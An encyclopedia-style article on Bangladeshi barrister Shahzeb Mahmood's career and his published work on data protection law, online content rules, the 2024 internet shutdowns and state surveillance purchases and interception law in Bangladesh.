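# Shahzeb Mahmood: legal career and published work on surveillance, data protection and platforms in Bangladesh

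## Training, legal practice and work at Tech Global Institute

Shahzeb Mahmood is a Bangladeshi barrister and the head of research at Tech Global Institute (TGI), a nonprofit that works on technology policy for the Global South. He focuses on internet law in Bangladesh, particularly the powers to collect personal data, restrict what people post, shut down the internet and intercept communications. Nearly all of his known signed work appeared in The Daily Star, an English-language newspaper in Dhaka, where his author page lists seven articles from September 2021 to October 2025.

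He has published only seven articles in the paper, in bursts, mostly when a rule was still in draft or had just come into force. A draft data protection act prompted the first, and proposed rules for online content prompted one of the two that followed in February 2022. His next article appeared about two and a half years later, on 8 August 2024, three days after the government fell. The last came out ten days after a new government issued its own data protection law.

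His work has readers outside Bangladesh. The EU Agency for Asylum, which helps European states assess asylum claims, cited him in a July 2025 paper. In 2024 the Internet Society, an international nonprofit, posted *How to Fix the Legacy of Internet Shutdowns in Bangladesh*, an extract from his September 2024 article, on its site for tracking internet disruptions. This is weaker evidence, because the Society credited the newspaper without naming him, which suggests interest in the argument more than in the author.

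The articles span a change of regime. Sheikh Hasina's Awami League governed Bangladesh from 2009 until August 2024. In July 2024, student protests over a government quota policy grew into a mass uprising, and on the evening of 18 July the government cut both broadband and mobile data, according to The Daily Star's *How Gen Z kept connected after the internet shutdown*. Hasina fled in early August. An unelected interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus then ran the country until February 2026, when the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won a landslide and Tarique Rahman became prime minister, as Greenleaf and Al Razi explain in *Bangladesh’s unconventional data privacy Ordinance*. With no parliament sitting, the interim government legislated by ordinance, a law that the executive makes alone. Two of its ordinances matter for Mahmood's later work. The Personal Data Protection Ordinance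 (PDPO) of October 2025 was the country's first general data protection law, and the National Data Management Ordinance (NDMO) was a companion law on state data systems. A Personal Data Protection Act has followed. *Is privacy truly protected in Bangladesh?* (2026), a reader's letter in The Financial Express, welcomed the Act as an important step.

Mahmood wrote three articles under the Awami League government and four under the interim government. As of May 2026, his author page listed none from after the election.

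### Barrister, associate and research associate

The fullest short biography is Tech Policy Press' *Shahzeb Mahmood*, a contributor page at an online publication about technology and democracy. It identifies him as a barrister of Lincoln's Inn, one of the four Inns of Court in London. Lawyers become barristers in England and Wales when one of these Inns calls them to the Bar, which no other body can do. Many Bangladeshi lawyers qualify this way and then work in Bangladesh, where "Barrister" is used as a title before the name. The print edition of The Daily Star (2021) carried his first article under the byline "Barrister Shahzeb Mahmood".

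The title alone does not give anyone the right to plead in a Bangladeshi court; a lawyer must also enrol as an advocate. Some lawyers hold both qualifications. Saqeb Mahbub's profile at the Dhaka law firm Mahbub & Company, for example, lists a call to the English Bar by Lincoln's Inn and more than ten years as an advocate at the Supreme Court of Bangladesh. Mahmood's biographies mention only the English qualification, but they are a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence of whether he is also an advocate. The biographies at The Daily Star and Tech Policy Press also omit his degrees, the year of his call and the date he joined TGI.

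According to his Tech Policy Press biography, Mahmood worked at a "top-tier law firm", where he advised multinational telecom and technology corporations, including some of the FAANG companies (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google), on legal, regulatory and policy questions. The biography does not name the firm, but the author note under *Bangladesh's new data protection act*, his September 2021 article in The Daily Star, identifies him as an associate (a lawyer who is not a partner) at Syed Ishtiaq Ahmed & Associates. Chambers and Partners, which ranks law firms, placed this firm in Band 1, its highest, in its 2024 Asia-Pacific guide. It is very likely the firm in the biography, though no source explicitly confirms this.

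A lawyer who advises foreign technology companies has a professional interest in how much a data law burdens them, and one of Mahmood's complaints in 2021 was that the draft act placed too great a burden on small businesses and foreign providers. It is not clear whether he was already advising such companies then. But the article does not read as industry advocacy, because he also called for tighter limits on what companies may do with data after a user has clicked "agree", and among the dangers of storing data in Bangladesh he gave most weight to state surveillance.

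While at the firm, Mahmood was also a research associate at the Centre for Governance Studies (CGS), a non-profit think tank in Dhaka, a post he held by September 2021. Founded in 2004, CGS does research, media advocacy and dialogue on democratic governance and economic development. Its clients include multinational firms, diplomatic missions and government departments, and its partners have included the United Nations Development Programme and the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-making body.

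It is unclear when he left CGS. The Daily Star described him as a research associate there in mid-August 2024 and again in the third week of September, two days after his article on internet shutdowns. But a news report that September quoted him as TGI's "Head of Research, Legal, and Policy". He may have held both posts for a while, or the newspaper may have been slow to update his description, as is common with author pages. Neither explanation establishes when he started at TGI. By May 2026, his author page listed TGI as his employer and gave a shorter title, head of research. It is not known whether his role had narrowed or only the title had changed.

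The author page lists the same articles first under the CGS description and later under the TGI one, so the law-firm associate of 2021 and the TGI researcher are the same man.

### Tech Global Institute and the system it studies

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya founded TGI and is its executive director. The Oxford Internet Institute, where she has been a visiting policy fellow, describes TGI as a nonprofit for "advancing equity in technology design and governance for the Global South". Before that she ran Meta's public policy work for Bangladesh, and her teams there dealt with the government and handled questions of content rules, privacy and transparency. Two of TGI's senior people therefore learned the field partly by working for platform companies, Diya as an employee and Mahmood as an outside lawyer. That experience is useful for studying how platforms respond to government orders, but a sceptical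 reader may want to keep it in mind when TGI criticises a law that those companies also dislike.

Another colleague, Disha Verma, leads the institute's Asia programmes, according to her profile from Ashoka University in India, where she holds a fellowship.

Mahmood has no known joint articles with Diya or Verma, who share his employer. Diya writes on the same subjects as Mahmood in the same newspaper. *Beyond the Shadows*, an essay she signed alone during the interim government, is a good guide to the agencies and laws that recur in his work.

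Diya begins with Article 43 of the constitution, which protects the privacy of correspondence and other communication but allows "reasonable restrictions" for national security, public order or public morals. She argues that neither parliament nor the courts have ever defined "national security" or "public order" in this context, so the agencies that rely on the exceptions have in practice decided how broadly they apply.

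The Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulation Act of 2001 (the Telecommunication Act) puts that exception into practice. Section 97A, which Mahmood cites by its Bangla lettering as 97Ka, lets the government authorise security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies to intercept and record communications. The state regulator, the Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission (BTRC), requires mobile operators, internet providers and the companies that run the international gateways to help with "intelligence gathering" as a condition of their licences. These companies must provide the connection for an authorised agency, so the agency does not have to break in.

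Much of the interception goes through the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC). It began as the National Monitoring Centre, and in 2013 the government brought it under the Ministry of Home Affairs. Diya thinks this move relied on too broad a reading of the Telecommunication Act. The official purpose was to catch militants. She traces the wider build-up to the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when Western governments gave Bangladesh technical help against terrorist financing. The killings of bloggers between 2013 and 2015 and the 2016 attack on the Holey Artisan bakery in Dhaka then served to justify extending surveillance to blogs and social media.

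After the uprising, civil society and industry groups called for the government to dismantle the NTMC and repeal the Cyber Security Act of 2023, which lets police demand information from service providers without clear judicial oversight. Diya's main argument is that doing both would leave most of the surveillance system in place. Other statutes give similar powers, the licence conditions would remain, and several police and intelligence units run their own operations. State agencies can also access the national identity database, which links to biometric, banking and telephone records. She wants independent judicial oversight of interception, limits on how long agencies keep data, a review of the state's spyware contracts and a way for people to seek redress. The argument is persuasive on its own terms, since an agency that loses one legal basis can turn to another. It also means that reform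 would take much longer than closing the NTMC, and the essay does not say which law to repeal first.

Diya and Mahmood both oppose data localisation, a legal duty to store certain data inside the country. Diya wants the data protection law to drop any such requirement because local storage makes surveillance easier where institutions are weak. Mahmood had raised the same objection in 2021, three years before Diya, his director, wrote her essay. At the time, the newspaper described him as a law-firm associate and CGS researcher.

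### Stated fields and signed work

Tech Policy Press lists his research interests as platform accountability, cyber intrusion technologies, antitrust actions and strategic litigation, with a focus on the Global South. By its account, his interest in how a technology's design and internal processes fail links these topics. The Daily Star lists platform accountability, surveillance and data protection, which are closer to what he has published there.

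Platform accountability means holding social media and other online services answerable for the effects of their design and decisions. It covers, for example, a recommendation system that spreads a false rumour, or a company's choice to obey or resist a government order to remove a post.

Cyber intrusion technologies, mainly spyware, are tools for getting into a phone or computer. They work differently from the interception that the Telecommunication Act provides for. A wiretap at the operator's end captures what passes over the network, so if a message is end-to-end encrypted, the agency gets scrambled text and a record of who contacted whom. Spyware sits on the device and can read the message before the phone encrypts it or after it decrypts it, without the operator's help. Diya recounts that fear of surveillance had pushed people in Bangladesh off public platforms and on to private, encrypted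 messaging. A state that wants to monitor those messages therefore has a reason to buy intrusion tools, and Diya cites an international investigation that identified at least 13 suppliers of surveillance technology to the country.

Mahmood's stated interests include antitrust and strategic litigation. Antitrust is the American name for competition law, which restrains companies from using market power to shut out rivals or exploit customers. Strategic litigation means bringing a case in the hope that the judgment will change the law or its practice for many people besides the claimant. He has no known signed articles or talks on competition law. One of his 2022 articles concerns rules that grew out of a public interest lawsuit, but there is no sign that he took part in the case. Tech Policy Press introduces him as a contributor, but no article of his there is known by title.

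Mahmood also has no known signed work on artificial intelligence. The 2021 article mentions machine learning once, in a criticism of the draft data law's reach. He objected that the act would treat a small shop in Sajek, a remote hill valley, the same way as a company that uses machine-learning algorithms to collect large datasets. Anything TGI has published on AI under its own name is the institute's position, and the research at Ashoka on how the Indian state uses AI is Verma's.

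## Early articles on data protection, online content and internet shutdowns, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Bangladesh had a constitutional right to private communication but no general law on what companies or ministries could do with personal data. Mahmood's first article, published in The Daily Star that September, reviewed the government's first attempt at such a law. He used the draft that was on the website of the Digital Security Agency, the state's cyber security body, on 1 June 2021.

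### The 2021 draft data protection act

The draft would have required organisations to obtain free, specific and clear consent before collecting personal data, and to let people withdraw it. Each organisation would also have had to appoint a data protection officer, carry out an annual audit and keep "at least one serving copy" of its data on a server in Bangladesh, even when the law let it send the data abroad. Mahmood called this last requirement data mirroring; it is a milder form of data localisation. A new data protection office would have enforced the law and kept a public register of everyone who held data. Breaches could have led to prison, and police could have arrested suspects without a warrant.

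Mahmood thought the draft covered far too many businesses. About 98 percent of firms in Bangladesh are small or medium-sized, and few could afford a data officer and a yearly audit. He proposed that the law bind a business only if it had both sufficient financial resources and sufficient business connected to Bangladesh. This is the weakest of his proposals, because a firm's wealth is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A small clinic may hold more sensitive records than a large cement company. His own complaint that the draft treated a village shop like a company that harvests large datasets supports a test based on the data a business handles.

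He was also sceptical of consent. He cited a Deloitte survey in which 97 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds accepted terms without reading them, and an experiment in which 98 percent of participants agreed to give up their first-born child as payment. But he saw no viable alternative to consent, so he wanted the law to limit what companies could later do with the data and to let people opt out without losing the service.

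He preferred to allow data transfers to approved countries without requiring a copy to stay in Bangladesh. If the government insisted on a local copy, he wanted necessity and proportionality tests to limit state access. He also asked for a regulator independent of the Digital Security Agency, warnings before fines, no personal liability for company staff, and at least three years for businesses and state bodies to prepare.

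He mentioned the exemption for security agencies only in a parenthesis, but it was important. The Daily Star reported the same month, in *Personal Data Protection Law*, that the version of the law it had obtained would not apply to agencies building a case against someone. People would therefore lose their data rights while the state was using their data against them.

Others soon raised similar concerns. Global Voices' *Bangladesh's upcoming Data Protection Act may suppress, not protect, citizens rights* (2021) also objected to the burden on small firms, and reported that Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group, wanted a public consultation. The government opened its next draft to comment in 2022, but critics still thought the text was dangerous. In Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2022), Amnesty's South Asia campaigner, Saad Hammadi, said the bill's vague wording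 would let the authorities access encrypted messages on personal devices, physically or remotely. A version from March 2023 added a right to appeal against the regulator's decisions, according to IAPP's *Enforcement of Bangladesh's draft data protection law takes shape* (2023), but the regulator was still a government-backed agency. That month, Weymouth (2023), in *Inside Bangladesh's new data protection laws*, reported criticism that the government's enforcement powers had too few limits. No data protection law came into force until the ordinance of 2025.

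### Privacy without a privacy law

Mahmood's second article, *Right to privacy in Bangladesh in the internet era* (The Daily Star, 2022), took a broader view. It appeared in the newspaper's supplement on digital transformation. He began by noting that parliament had passed no substantive privacy law in the 50 years since Bangladesh adopted its constitution. The regulator was counting 126.6 million active internet subscriptions at the time, although Mahmood warned that this figure included anyone who had gone online once in the previous 90 days.

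Much of the article is about intrusion by private parties. He criticised news outlets that had spent months covering the personal lives of women such as the film actress Pori Moni. He also argued that existing laws against impersonation and pornography were not designed for deepfakes, which use artificial intelligence to make people appear to say or do things they never did.

In the same Daily Star article, he cited three scattered court rulings that supported privacy, none of them a landmark judgment. In 2016 a court called privacy "an essential foundation of the freedom of dissent". In *The State v Oli* (2019) the High Court reminded the telecom regulator, the BTRC, of its duty to protect private communication. In 2021 a trial court in the western district of Jhenaidah reportedly rebuked a civil servant for seizing a man's phone and reading his encrypted messages.

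He therefore proposed that Parliament pass a data privacy law and that the courts recognise invasion of privacy as a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. The tort would help someone whose phone an official had searched, but it would do less for victims of deepfakes because, as Mahmood himself noted, the creator is often impossible to find and a trial puts the material in front of the public and the press.

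The state exemption was now one of his main objections to the draft data law. He argued that, combined with local storage, it would let agencies monitor critics without accountability. He also rejected the economic case for local storage, because data centres create construction jobs only briefly and then run with few staff.

### The lawsuit over streaming and the BTRC's content rules

Ten days later, in The Daily Star's *A deep dive into proposed online content regulations*, Mahmood wrote that the BTRC had largely copied its draft rules from India's Information Technology Rules of 2021. The rules originated in a public interest lawsuit in the summer of 2020, which claimed that the government had violated constitutional rights by failing to regulate what streaming services showed. The High Court issued a directive in January 2021, and the BTRC and the information ministry each began drafting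 a framework. The BTRC's draft also covered social media and private messaging.

The draft asked four main things of platforms:

- **Tracing:** a messaging service had to identify the first sender of a message within Bangladesh if a court or the BTRC ordered it to.
- **Removal:** a platform had to take down content within 72 hours of a request from a government agency.
- **Registration:** foreign companies had to register locally.
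- **Resident staff:** they also had to appoint officers living in Bangladesh.

A company that ignored a removal order risked a fine of up to 300 crore taka (about $35 million), and the people responsible risked up to five years in prison.

Tracing is difficult on services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp. To identify who first sent a message, the company would need a record linking each message to its sender. WhatsApp compared this to keeping a fingerprint of every message and said it would break the encryption. Under the draft, a tracing order need not reveal the content of a message. Mahmood gave this promise little weight because other laws already let the authorities demand that content. He added that skilled criminals could impersonate a sender, so the rule would mostly expose ordinary users, journalists and activists.

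His main proposal was a "safe harbour", a rule that limits a platform's liability for what its users post. Without one, he argued, a platform that faces heavy penalties will delete lawful posts to be safe. Indian law has a safe harbour, which a platform can lose if it breaks the Indian rules. The BTRC made the problem worse by copying the duties in those rules without the safe harbour.

His objection to the 72-hour limit is less convincing. At the time, India's rules allowed only 36 hours for some government removal orders, so the deadline was not unusually short. His stronger argument is that no judge had to approve a request and no platform could appeal against one.

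He wrote that platforms had been "woefully slow to solve the problems they create", and he did not oppose regulation as such. He wanted the BTRC to treat different kinds of service differently, study the likely costs, and consult companies and constitutional experts before it went further.

The Daily Star took a similar position. *The Sound and the Fury* pointed out that even women selling saris over Facebook Live would have to register. *We don't need another DSA-like tool of manipulation* compared the draft with the Digital Security Act of 2018, which the authorities had often used against online critics. It also reused Mahmood's phrase "predictable, future-proof and fit for purpose", so the paper's own opinion writers had very likely read his article.

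He also joined Biyani, De Guzman and colleagues, from the Internet Society and the digital rights group Access Now, in writing an assessment of how the draft might affect the internet. The Society therefore already knew his work when it posted an extract from his shutdown article in 2024.

In *Bangladesh*, an opinion piece for the Thomson Reuters Foundation site Context, Mahmood considered the content rules and the data bill together. The rules would make platforms trace and remove posts, and the bill would make them store users' posts and messages inside the country. He argued that the two would give state agencies new ways to monitor people under existing surveillance laws. He cited a report that at least 2,244 people had faced accusations under the country's cyber security law between January 2020 and February 2022. He also noted that Access Now and 44 other organisations had asked the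 BTRC to withdraw the rules.

There is no known final version of the BTRC's rules, and it is unclear whether the regulator formally abandoned them.

### Constitutional reform after the uprising

Mahmood's next article, *Revolution to reform*, was not about technology. The Daily Star published it on 8 August 2024, as Bangladesh was waiting for an interim government to take office. He wrote it with Diya and Rubayat Khan, co-founder of the activism platform Jagoree. The author note described Mahmood as a researcher at the University of New South Wales.

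The three authors wanted the new government to have a legal basis that no court could overturn. This was hard to find, because a 2011 amendment had removed the constitution's provision for caretaker governments. They considered a presidential ordinance, but warned that the next elected parliament might undo it. They also considered a referendum, followed by approval from the country's highest court on the ground of necessity.

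They thought that 90 or 120 days was too short to prepare a fair election, but also warned of the dangers of a long unelected government, including a military takeover from within. They proposed that accountability for the killings of protesters begin with fact-finding supported by the United Nations, because they doubted that the existing courts could hold fair trials. They also proposed that the interim government agree a plan for constitutional reform with the public, which the next elected government would have to ratify as its first task. Their suggested reforms included term limits for leaders, a second chamber of parliament and an end to Article 70, which restricts how members of parliament may vote.

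### The argument against internet shutdowns

The fifth article, in September 2024, covered the shutdowns of that July and August. The Financial Express' *Experts favour written orders to prevent future blackouts* traces the first restrictions to 15 July, when mobile operators received instructions to limit access, particularly on university campuses. Mobile internet was completely off by 17 July, a day earlier than some accounts say, and broadband followed on 18 July. Sourav's *Digital Control vs. Digital Rights* counts five consecutive days of full blackout and 11 days without mobile internet.

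Mahmood's argument, as the Internet Society extract and the summary on his Daily Star author page present it, runs as follows:

1. Fundamental rights are the default, and restrictions on them are exceptions.
2. A law that restricts a right must be reasonably certain and predictable, and officials must use their discretion fairly and within limits set in advance.
3. In 2024 the BTRC and the NTMC, the state's interception agency, issued shutdown orders at the direction of the telecom minister, Zunaid Ahmed Palak, without judicial or administrative approval.
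4. The government therefore broke these principles, and shutdowns are "by nature, unlawful".

The conclusion about 2024 is well supported. The Bangladesh Today reported that an inquiry for the telecom ministry found Palak had given his instructions verbally. In April 2026 a BTRC official told a tribunal that the orders had gone out through a WhatsApp group, according to bdnews24.com's *Internet shut down via WhatsApp group on Palak's orders* (2026). The accounts agree, although both emerged after the government fell, when officials had good reason to blame Palak.

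These steps do not show that every shutdown is unlawful, because the constitution allows exceptions to rights, and an exception can be lawful if it meets the conditions. Article 39(2) permits restrictions on free speech for reasons that include state security, public order and preventing incitement to an offence, as a legal column in The Daily Star explains. A government could argue that rumours spread quickly during a riot, that attackers use the same networks as everyone else, and that a brief shutdown may save lives. It could also cite section 97 of the Telecommunication Act, which the BTRC later gave as its legal basis, according to another report in The Daily Star.

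Mahmood's broader conclusion also depends on the premise that a shutdown always restricts more than public order requires. This is very plausible for a nationwide blackout, which cuts off millions of people who have done nothing wrong, along with the hospitals and banks they depend on. It is less obvious for an hour-long shutdown in one neighbourhood.

The facts of 2024 also gave little support to the public order case. Palak first cited "uncertainties" around the protests, then blamed damage to data centres. Internet Society's *Bangladeshi internet blackout due to government orders not data center fire* reports that the ministry's inquiry found that there had been no data centre fire and that Palak had "misled the nation". A government confident in its public order grounds would have had little need for a false story. The BTRC itself later said that the shutdowns had served the former government's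 political interests. Hosain (2025) adds in *The July Revolution* that state forces carried out most of the killings while the internet was down, and that United Nations investigators found a link between the killings and the shutdown.

### Whether the law now bars shutdowns

The interim government moved towards a ban on internet shutdowns. A draft cyber security ordinance included a right to access the internet at all times. Tech Policy Press' *Bangladesh interim government's right to uninterrupted internet access is a sham* argued that this right was unlikely to restrain the executive in practice. The telecom ministry then told the BTRC to remove the shutdown power from the Telecommunication Act, according to Prothom Alo's *Internet shutdown to be prohibited*. The draft that followed said no connection or service "shall be shut down, disrupted or restricted under any circumstances". The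 Daily Star's *The draft Telecommunication Ordinance 2025* welcomed this wording but argued that one clause would not survive a change in political will without stronger institutions.

The government later adopted an ordinance that prohibits shutdowns, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Bangladesh prohibits internet shutdowns under major telecom reform*. But an ordinance lapses 30 days after it comes before a new parliament unless parliament passes it into law, and it is unclear whether the parliament elected in February 2026 did so. Mahmood, Diya and Khan had warned about this weakness in August 2024.

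Even a permanent ban would be hard to enforce against a minister who gives orders by phone. Another legal column in The Daily Star described a foreign model in which the state must publish every shutdown order and a committee must review the reasons within seven days. In *The prolonged internet shutdown sets a dangerous precedent*, written during the 2024 crisis, Tabassum (2024) proposed that telecom and technology companies disclose the shutdown requests they receive. That would make it harder to keep an order secret, though a company that depends on the BTRC for its licence would take a risk by publishing one.

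## Research on state surveillance, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, the month of his article on internet shutdowns, Mahmood also spoke about state surveillance. At a roundtable in Dhaka on 15 September, he said that at least four laws and more than a dozen regulatory guidelines let law enforcement agencies monitor citizens, while Bangladesh had no robust law to protect privacy or personal data. The Daily Star (2024), which organised the event with TGI, reported his remarks the next day. He also discussed competition, one of his stated interests, and said that the Competition Act of 2012 and several consumer and e-commerce rules did not suit digital markets.

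Ten months later, the EU Agency for Asylum cited the remark as legal background in a briefing, *Surveillance and profiling of protesters under the interim government* (2025). The agency found little information on its main question, whether the authorities were still watching protesters. Its researchers, who usually have five to ten days for such a briefing, took Mahmood's words from the newspaper and misdated the roundtable to October, so the citation is a sign of his standing but does not confirm his count. The briefing also cites the UN human rights office's finding that the police, military intelligence and other agencies had "extensive and unchecked access" to surveillance information through the NTMC.

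By August 2025 TGI was counting more than 20 laws. This count is higher than Mahmood's "at least four" because it includes laws that help surveillance only indirectly. Diya told The Daily Star (2025) that the relevant laws included those on narcotics, trade and import controls. By contrast, a legal summary by the telecom group Telenor, hosted by the Global Network Initiative (2017), calls section 97A of the Telecommunication Act the "sole statutory basis" for the government's surveillance and censorship powers. Parliament added the section in 2006. Besides interception, it lets the government authorise agencies to block calls or data on grounds of national security or public order.

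The word "sole" is probably too strong, since Mahmood points out that the Telegraph Act of 1885 also allows interception. But the summary is a useful corrective to the larger count, because rewriting section 97A would change far more than rewriting a rule on imports.

### "The Digital Police State"

TGI published *The Digital Police State: Surveillance, Secrecy and State Power in Bangladesh* in August 2025. According to Dhaka Stream, the 70-page report followed a year of research and drew on government records and Cypriot export documents. Press accounts credit the institute and name no individual authors, so Mahmood's role in the report is unclear. The Daily Star (2025) printed a version of his August article on 2 August, in which he referred to "our investigation" into surveillance purchases. The online version of 12 August attributes the investigation to TGI.

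The report estimates that Bangladesh spent nearly $190 million on at least 160 surveillance technologies between 2015 and 2025. At least $40 million went on Israeli-origin equipment, although Bangladesh has no formal ties with Israel and bans direct purchases. The NTMC was the largest buyer, spending nearly $90 million between 2018 and 2024, mostly on tools for intercepting network traffic and extracting data from devices. The police and the Rapid Action Battalion (Rab), an elite police unit, bought equipment to intercept and jam mobile and Wi-Fi signals, mainly for controlling crowds and watching protests.

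These totals are rough and, according to the report, probably too low because many records are missing. Press accounts of the report also disagree on the NTMC's spending. The New Nation puts it at more than $100 million, or 58 percent of the total, whereas $90 million would be about 47 percent.

An investigation in The Daily Star provides a partial check on TGI's findings. Its reporters used import data and a contract to trace purchases of Tk 1,382 crore (13.8 billion taka) by the NTMC, the police and Rab between 2016 and 2024. The Report's *AL spent $190 million on surveillance tech to suppress opposition* (2025) converts TGI's total to 22.4 billion taka. The newspaper's figure should be lower, because it covers fewer agencies and years and includes only imports under certain customs codes. Like TGI, the newspaper identified the NTMC as the largest buyer, and it put the agency's share of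 the spending at about 65 percent. This agreement makes the broad pattern look sound, though not the exact sums.

In his article, Mahmood writes that agencies acquired more than 200 devices and software systems between 2016 and 2024, and he attributes the figure to TGI. The report gives a figure of at least 160 technologies over a longer period, and no source explains the difference.

TGI's boldest claim is that purchases "rose sharply before or just after" the 2018 and 2024 elections, from which it infers that the government probably used the tools to suppress opposition. But spending peaked in 2022, when agencies spent $88.3 million, close to half of the total for the whole period. That was at least a year before the January 2024 election. Large systems take time to install, which could explain the gap, and TGI did find that spending on location tracking and spyware increased ahead of the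 polls. Still, "before or just after" can cover a long period, and one big order can distort a year's total. In the newspaper's data, a single contract makes up about 60 percent of the NTMC's spending. The agency also got a new head in 2022, Major General Ziaul Ahsan, which might explain the peak just as well as the approaching election does.

Accounts of how agencies used the tools are better evidence of political motives. The Daily Star reports that opposition leaders, activists and journalists repeatedly said they could not make or receive calls at rally venues, and that Rab had bought jammers in 2016 and 2017. But the newspaper had no information on how many citizens had been targeted through the NTMC's much larger system.

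### Mahmood's argument about law and accountability

Mahmood's article in The Daily Star, *How Bangladesh has been building a digital police state*, is more about law than money. He follows a surveillance tool from the budget to the courts and argues that no one at any stage has both the duty and the power to stop its misuse.

He starts with secrecy over spending. In the 2023–24 financial year, the government allocated more than Tk 63,000 crore (about $5 billion) to the defence ministry, the Armed Forces Division and the Public Security Division, without disclosing how much was for surveillance. The total covers defence and policing as a whole, so it reveals little about surveillance spending. TGI's estimate for eleven years of surveillance purchases is less than 4 percent of that one-year total.

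Not every purchase is secret. The Daily Star's *Govt purchasing more tools for surveillance* reported that a cabinet committee had approved Tk 236 crore for NTMC equipment. According to CADE's *Tech Global Institute submission to the OHCHR on digital surveillance*, TGI later told the UN human rights office that many tools had come through public tenders and budget allocations. Mahmood's complaint is stronger if narrowed to the claim that parliament does not examine surveillance purchases as a whole, even though the public may hear of particular ones.

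Bangladesh's procurement and import laws set standards for competition and transparency, but according to Mahmood they do not require officials to consider whether a surveillance tool could violate human rights. An agency can therefore comply with these laws while buying a tool it cannot lawfully use. Officials who buy "in good faith" also have legal immunity.

Foreign export controls do not reliably fill this gap. The newspaper's investigation found that 12 of the 23 supplier countries restrict sales of surveillance equipment to repressive governments, but that many sales went through third countries. The manager of one reseller said, "We did not even know what the product being sent to Bangladesh was."

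Mahmood argues that the statutes use "monitoring" and "interception" without defining them narrowly, which lets an agency that has surveillance equipment decide when to use it. The telecom regulator's licences also require phone companies to assist with surveillance. He cites clause 25 of the 4G licence, which requires mobile operators to give security agencies real-time access to user information, bulk interception of data and live monitoring of databases. Operators must also report users whom the authorities have flagged as security threats. An operator that refuses risks prosecution, fines or the loss of its licence.

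The High Court came close to stopping this arrangement in *The State vs. Oli* (2019), when it held that routinely collecting telecommunications data without a warrant violates the right to privacy in Article 43 of the constitution. In principle, the ruling gives customers a strong case against an agency that routinely takes their call records. But the court issued no clear guidelines, so operators still have to choose between following the ruling and following the terms of their licences. Customers are also unlikely to know that there is anything to challenge.

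The NTMC's answers support Mahmood here. In 2025, six years after *Oli*, the newspaper asked the NTMC, the main interception agency, whether it obtained a magistrate's warrant before taking customer data from operators. The NTMC replied that the agencies using its platform "complete necessary processes at their end", but did not say whether those processes included a warrant.

Mahmood also criticises the phone companies, calling the silence of multinational subsidiaries "a profound abdication of corporate responsibility". The charge is notable because he used to advise multinational telecom firms. It is also in tension with his own point that licence pressure makes resistance "commercially untenable". It would be fairer to ask the companies for the kind of disclosure Tabassum proposed for shutdown requests than to ask them to refuse.

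The article is least convincing on how the state uses its surveillance powers. Mahmood concludes that the state "sees all, knows all, and answers to none", but his evidence supports the last claim much better than the first two. He shows that agencies have broad powers and expensive tools, but not how often they use them or against whom. He also ends by calling for reform without naming any particular reform. TGI's report, by contrast, proposes a commission to review the surveillance laws, a parliamentary oversight committee, and scrutiny of purchases by both parliament and the courts.

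### The security case for interception

Mahmood accepts that surveillance "is not inherently illegitimate" and that the state has a responsibility to protect the public. He cites assassinations, paramilitary mutinies and terrorist attacks, but objects that governments used each crisis to expand their powers and then turned those powers on their opponents.

The NTMC defended its work in The Daily Star, saying that investigators need interception to solve cases and identify suspects, and that countries around the world do the same. Its location system also helps the fire service and the 999 emergency line find victims. Emergency use is a good argument for being able to locate a particular phone quickly. It would also be a reasonable objection to requiring a judge's approval before every search, though a law could let rescuers act first and have a judge review the request afterwards.

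The newspaper found that the police and Rab had mostly bought tools for use against particular targets, whereas the NTMC had installed a system for mass interception. The need to find missing people does much less to justify the NTMC's system, because finding one person does not require an agency to collect everyone else's internet traffic. The NTMC confirmed that parts of the system were still in use a year after Hasina fell from power, but said it was only testing its equipment for inspecting and filtering internet traffic.

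### Changes to interception law, 2025 to 2026

At first, the interim government did more to act against officials in the surveillance agencies than to change the law. It dismissed and arrested the head of the NTMC, but in February 2025 rights groups and TGI complained in a joint statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2025), that the public could not see the government's proposed amendment to the Telecommunication Act. In August 2025, Mahmood wrote that there had been "no meaningful efforts" to restrain the system.

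Three months later, on 4 November, the telecom ministry published a draft that would have abolished the NTMC, as Dhaka Tribune's *Govt moves to abolish NTMC, outlaw internet shutdowns* (2025) reported. All lawful interception would have gone through one central platform, which could act only on the order of a court or an independent council. The president, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament would each have nominated one member of the council, and two retired judges would have filled the other seats. Unlawful interception would have carried up to ten years in prison. The Daily Star's *No illegal surveillance should be allowed* welcomed the draft but warned that the council could become ceremonial unless parliament, including the opposition, oversaw it.

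On 24 December, before the law was in force, the interim cabinet approved a revised version that replaced the NTMC with a new Centre for Information Support. Interception still needed a council's approval, but the council now consisted of officials and a minister and was no longer independent. Dhaka Tribune named the law minister as the council's head, while Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* named the home secretary. In both accounts, the executive would be approving its own surveillance. The Daily Star's *Oversight without independence?* (2025) argued that replacing the NTMC "won't matter if government retains the helm".

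The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, also criticised the process. The government had allowed ten days for comment on the November draft, then revised it without further consultation. According to DigiBangla Tech's *Telecom Reform Reshapes Regulation* (2026), the government issued the ordinance in February 2026, in its last days in office, and told the home ministry, which ran the NTMC, to write the detailed rules.

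The new parliament kept part of the reform by passing its own telecommunication amendment on 9 April 2026, but the Act was weaker than the ordinance. Eight organisations, including TGI, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, said it had removed many of the provisions on accountability, transparency and oversight while keeping broad interception powers, according to CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws*. The government had presumably made the cuts before it presented the bill, since DigiBangla Tech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026) reported no clause-by-clause amendments and no opposition.

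The NTMC was still buying equipment. On 20 May, a cabinet committee approved about Tk 95 crore for its content blocking and filtering system, The Asian Age reported in *Tk 95 crore will be spent on purchasing mobile phone surveillance equipment* (2026). The government invited only nine companies to bid because it considered the project highly confidential. The public learned the price and the winning bidder, but the report mentions no human rights review, which Mahmood had also found missing from the procurement rules.

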